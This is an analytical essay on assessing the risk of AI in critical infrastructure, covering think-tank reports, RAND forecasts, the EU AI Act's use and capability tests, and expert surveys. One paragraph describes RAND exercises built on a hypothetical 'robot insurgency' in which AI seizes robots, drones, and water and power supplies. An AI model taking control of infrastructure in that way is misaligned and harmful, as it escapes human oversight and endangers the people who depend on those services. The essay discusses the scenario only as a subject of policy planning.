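Some experts think that guidance is arriving too slowly. In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue after a year of research that infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems that they still struggle with. They also expect AI to replace staff gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in.

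Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a failed AI model might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed control system might cut off power or water. The comparison is a little unfair to utilities because it pairs a mild failure at a bank with a severe one at a utility. A bank's AI could also block payments for millions of people, and a utility's could misprint a bill. But their point that risk depends on what an AI system controls agrees with Idaho's ratings. Neither group measured how often such systems fail.

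### RAND's forecast of narrow AI

Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy of the research organisation RAND made a longer-term forecast in 2024. They divided AI into narrow intelligence, general intelligence and superintelligence. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)*, NISO's summary of their work, they concluded that AI would very likely still be narrow after ten years.

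That period runs until about 2034, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But the category of "narrow" AI has become much less useful. If it includes everything short of artificial general intelligence, it groups a load-forecasting tool with GPT-6.1 sol, which can set up and run grid studies from a plain request. GPT-4 was already general-purpose in 2023 by Aguirre's test of predictability. The forecast is already wrong if it is read to mean that infrastructure would face only single-purpose tools for ten years.

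The method may have contributed to this. RAND says the forecasters applied their own risk methodology and drew on research about smart cities, where much of the AI does specific jobs such as managing traffic. Gerstein also co-wrote the CSET workshop report, so the two documents are not entirely independent.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises about a "robot insurgency", in which AI takes control of robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Participants gave priority to analysing AI and cyber threats quickly, making infrastructure more resilient and preparing a detailed response plan in advance. The exercises tested how officials might respond and did not estimate how likely such a crisis is. Resilient infrastructure and a plan made in advance would help just as much after an accident with a specialised controller.

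### Use and capability in European law

The EU's AI Act applies one test based on what an AI system is used for and another based on what a general-purpose model can do. These roughly match the comparison between specialised AI in critical infrastructure and large language models.

Under the use test, AI is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating certain infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists six such areas: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. High-risk systems must meet requirements that include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

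Under EU law, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

A small grid controller would fail the capability test because it is not a general-purpose model. It would also be nowhere near the training threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training as six calculations per weight for each training example. For a network with a million weights and 100 million examples, that gives

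$$6 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{8} = 6 \times 10^{14}$$

which is about 17 billion times less than the threshold.

According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would class infrastructure AI as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. Systems that only provide information or optimise performance fall outside the category. A controller that disconnects equipment to prevent damage would therefore be high-risk, while one that only chooses cheaper generator settings might not be.

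The second case is open to doubt. According to another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, AI can qualify as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure can endanger health, safety or property. A controller meant only to save money could still cause a blackout by opening the wrong line. That risk would suggest that the controller is high-risk, but the exclusion for optimisation would suggest that it is not. The European Commission stresses that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

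A learned contingency checker is another difficult case, because a utility might argue that it only provides information, but a danger it missed could leave operators as unprepared as they were in Ohio in 2003.

Lawyers have to separate a language model in a control room from the system built around it. The table applies both tests.

| | Small grid controller | Language model in a control room |
|---|---|---|
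| Use test | High-risk if it directly protects equipment or people; uncertain if it only reduces costs | High-risk if it has a safety role; probably not if it only summarises information |
| Capability test | Does not apply | Systemic risk if the underlying model is advanced enough, whatever its job |
| Who has duties | The system's supplier and the utility, if the use is high-risk | The model's developer under the capability test; the supplier and utility too if the use is high-risk |

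A language model could therefore fall under both tests, but this doesn't mean European lawmakers consider it twice as dangerous. The capability test covers harm that could spread through the model's many users, most of whom have nothing to do with the grid. The use test would apply even to a small language model below the capability threshold if a utility gave it a safety role.

The duties for high-risk infrastructure AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a wider EU agreement moved them to 2 December 2027, Mondaq reports. Datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives another new date, 2 August 2028, for AI built into products such as robotics and industrial machinery. The December 2027 date applies to both the grid controller and the control-room assistant if they count as safety components. A robot that repairs substations might instead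 fall under the 2028 date.

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly. A supplier that sells a controller in early 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and this deadline could apply to some publicly owned utilities.

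Duties for general-purpose models began 28 months earlier, in August 2025. European officials postponed the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards that companies would need to follow were not ready, so the gap does not mean that they thought infrastructure AI was safer.

### Surveys and the scope of expert reports

The Idaho ratings reflect the opinions of four researchers, and the CSET findings came from a discussion. A survey could draw on many more people, but large surveys of AI experts have tended to cover advanced AI as a whole. In 2023, for example, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. In one question, they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5%.

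That result cannot be used to compare a grid controller with a language model. The researchers were not asked about either, and extinction is far worse than any plausible blackout. A more useful survey would include both AI researchers and grid engineers, because many of the former know little about protective relays and many of the latter know little about frontier models. It would ask both groups to estimate the yearly chance of a serious outage if each kind of AI did the same job, such as choosing switching actions without human approval. It would also need to ask about a conventional program, because a grid without AI can fail too.

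The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs with the backing of about 30 countries, is one of the most prominent summaries of expert opinion. It covers only general-purpose AI. The first full edition, in January 2025, said it chose this scope because general-purpose AI had advanced especially quickly and companies had deployed it widely. The choice was not based on a comparison that found specialised infrastructure systems less risky.

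The report's origins also suggest that this was a choice of scope. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration they signed there linked serious risks to highly capable general-purpose models, but also to some narrow AI that could cause comparable harm.

The narrower focus is sensible, partly because specialised systems differ so much that one report could hardly cover medical scanners, trading programs and protective relays in useful detail. Many of these systems also have established regulators, whereas few institutions were responsible for general-purpose models when work on the report began. The choice probably reflects a belief that the least understood dangers come from general-purpose AI, which the evidence on unexpected abilities partly supports. But well-understood dangers can still be large, as the danger from overgrown trees near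 power lines was before the blackout of August 2003.
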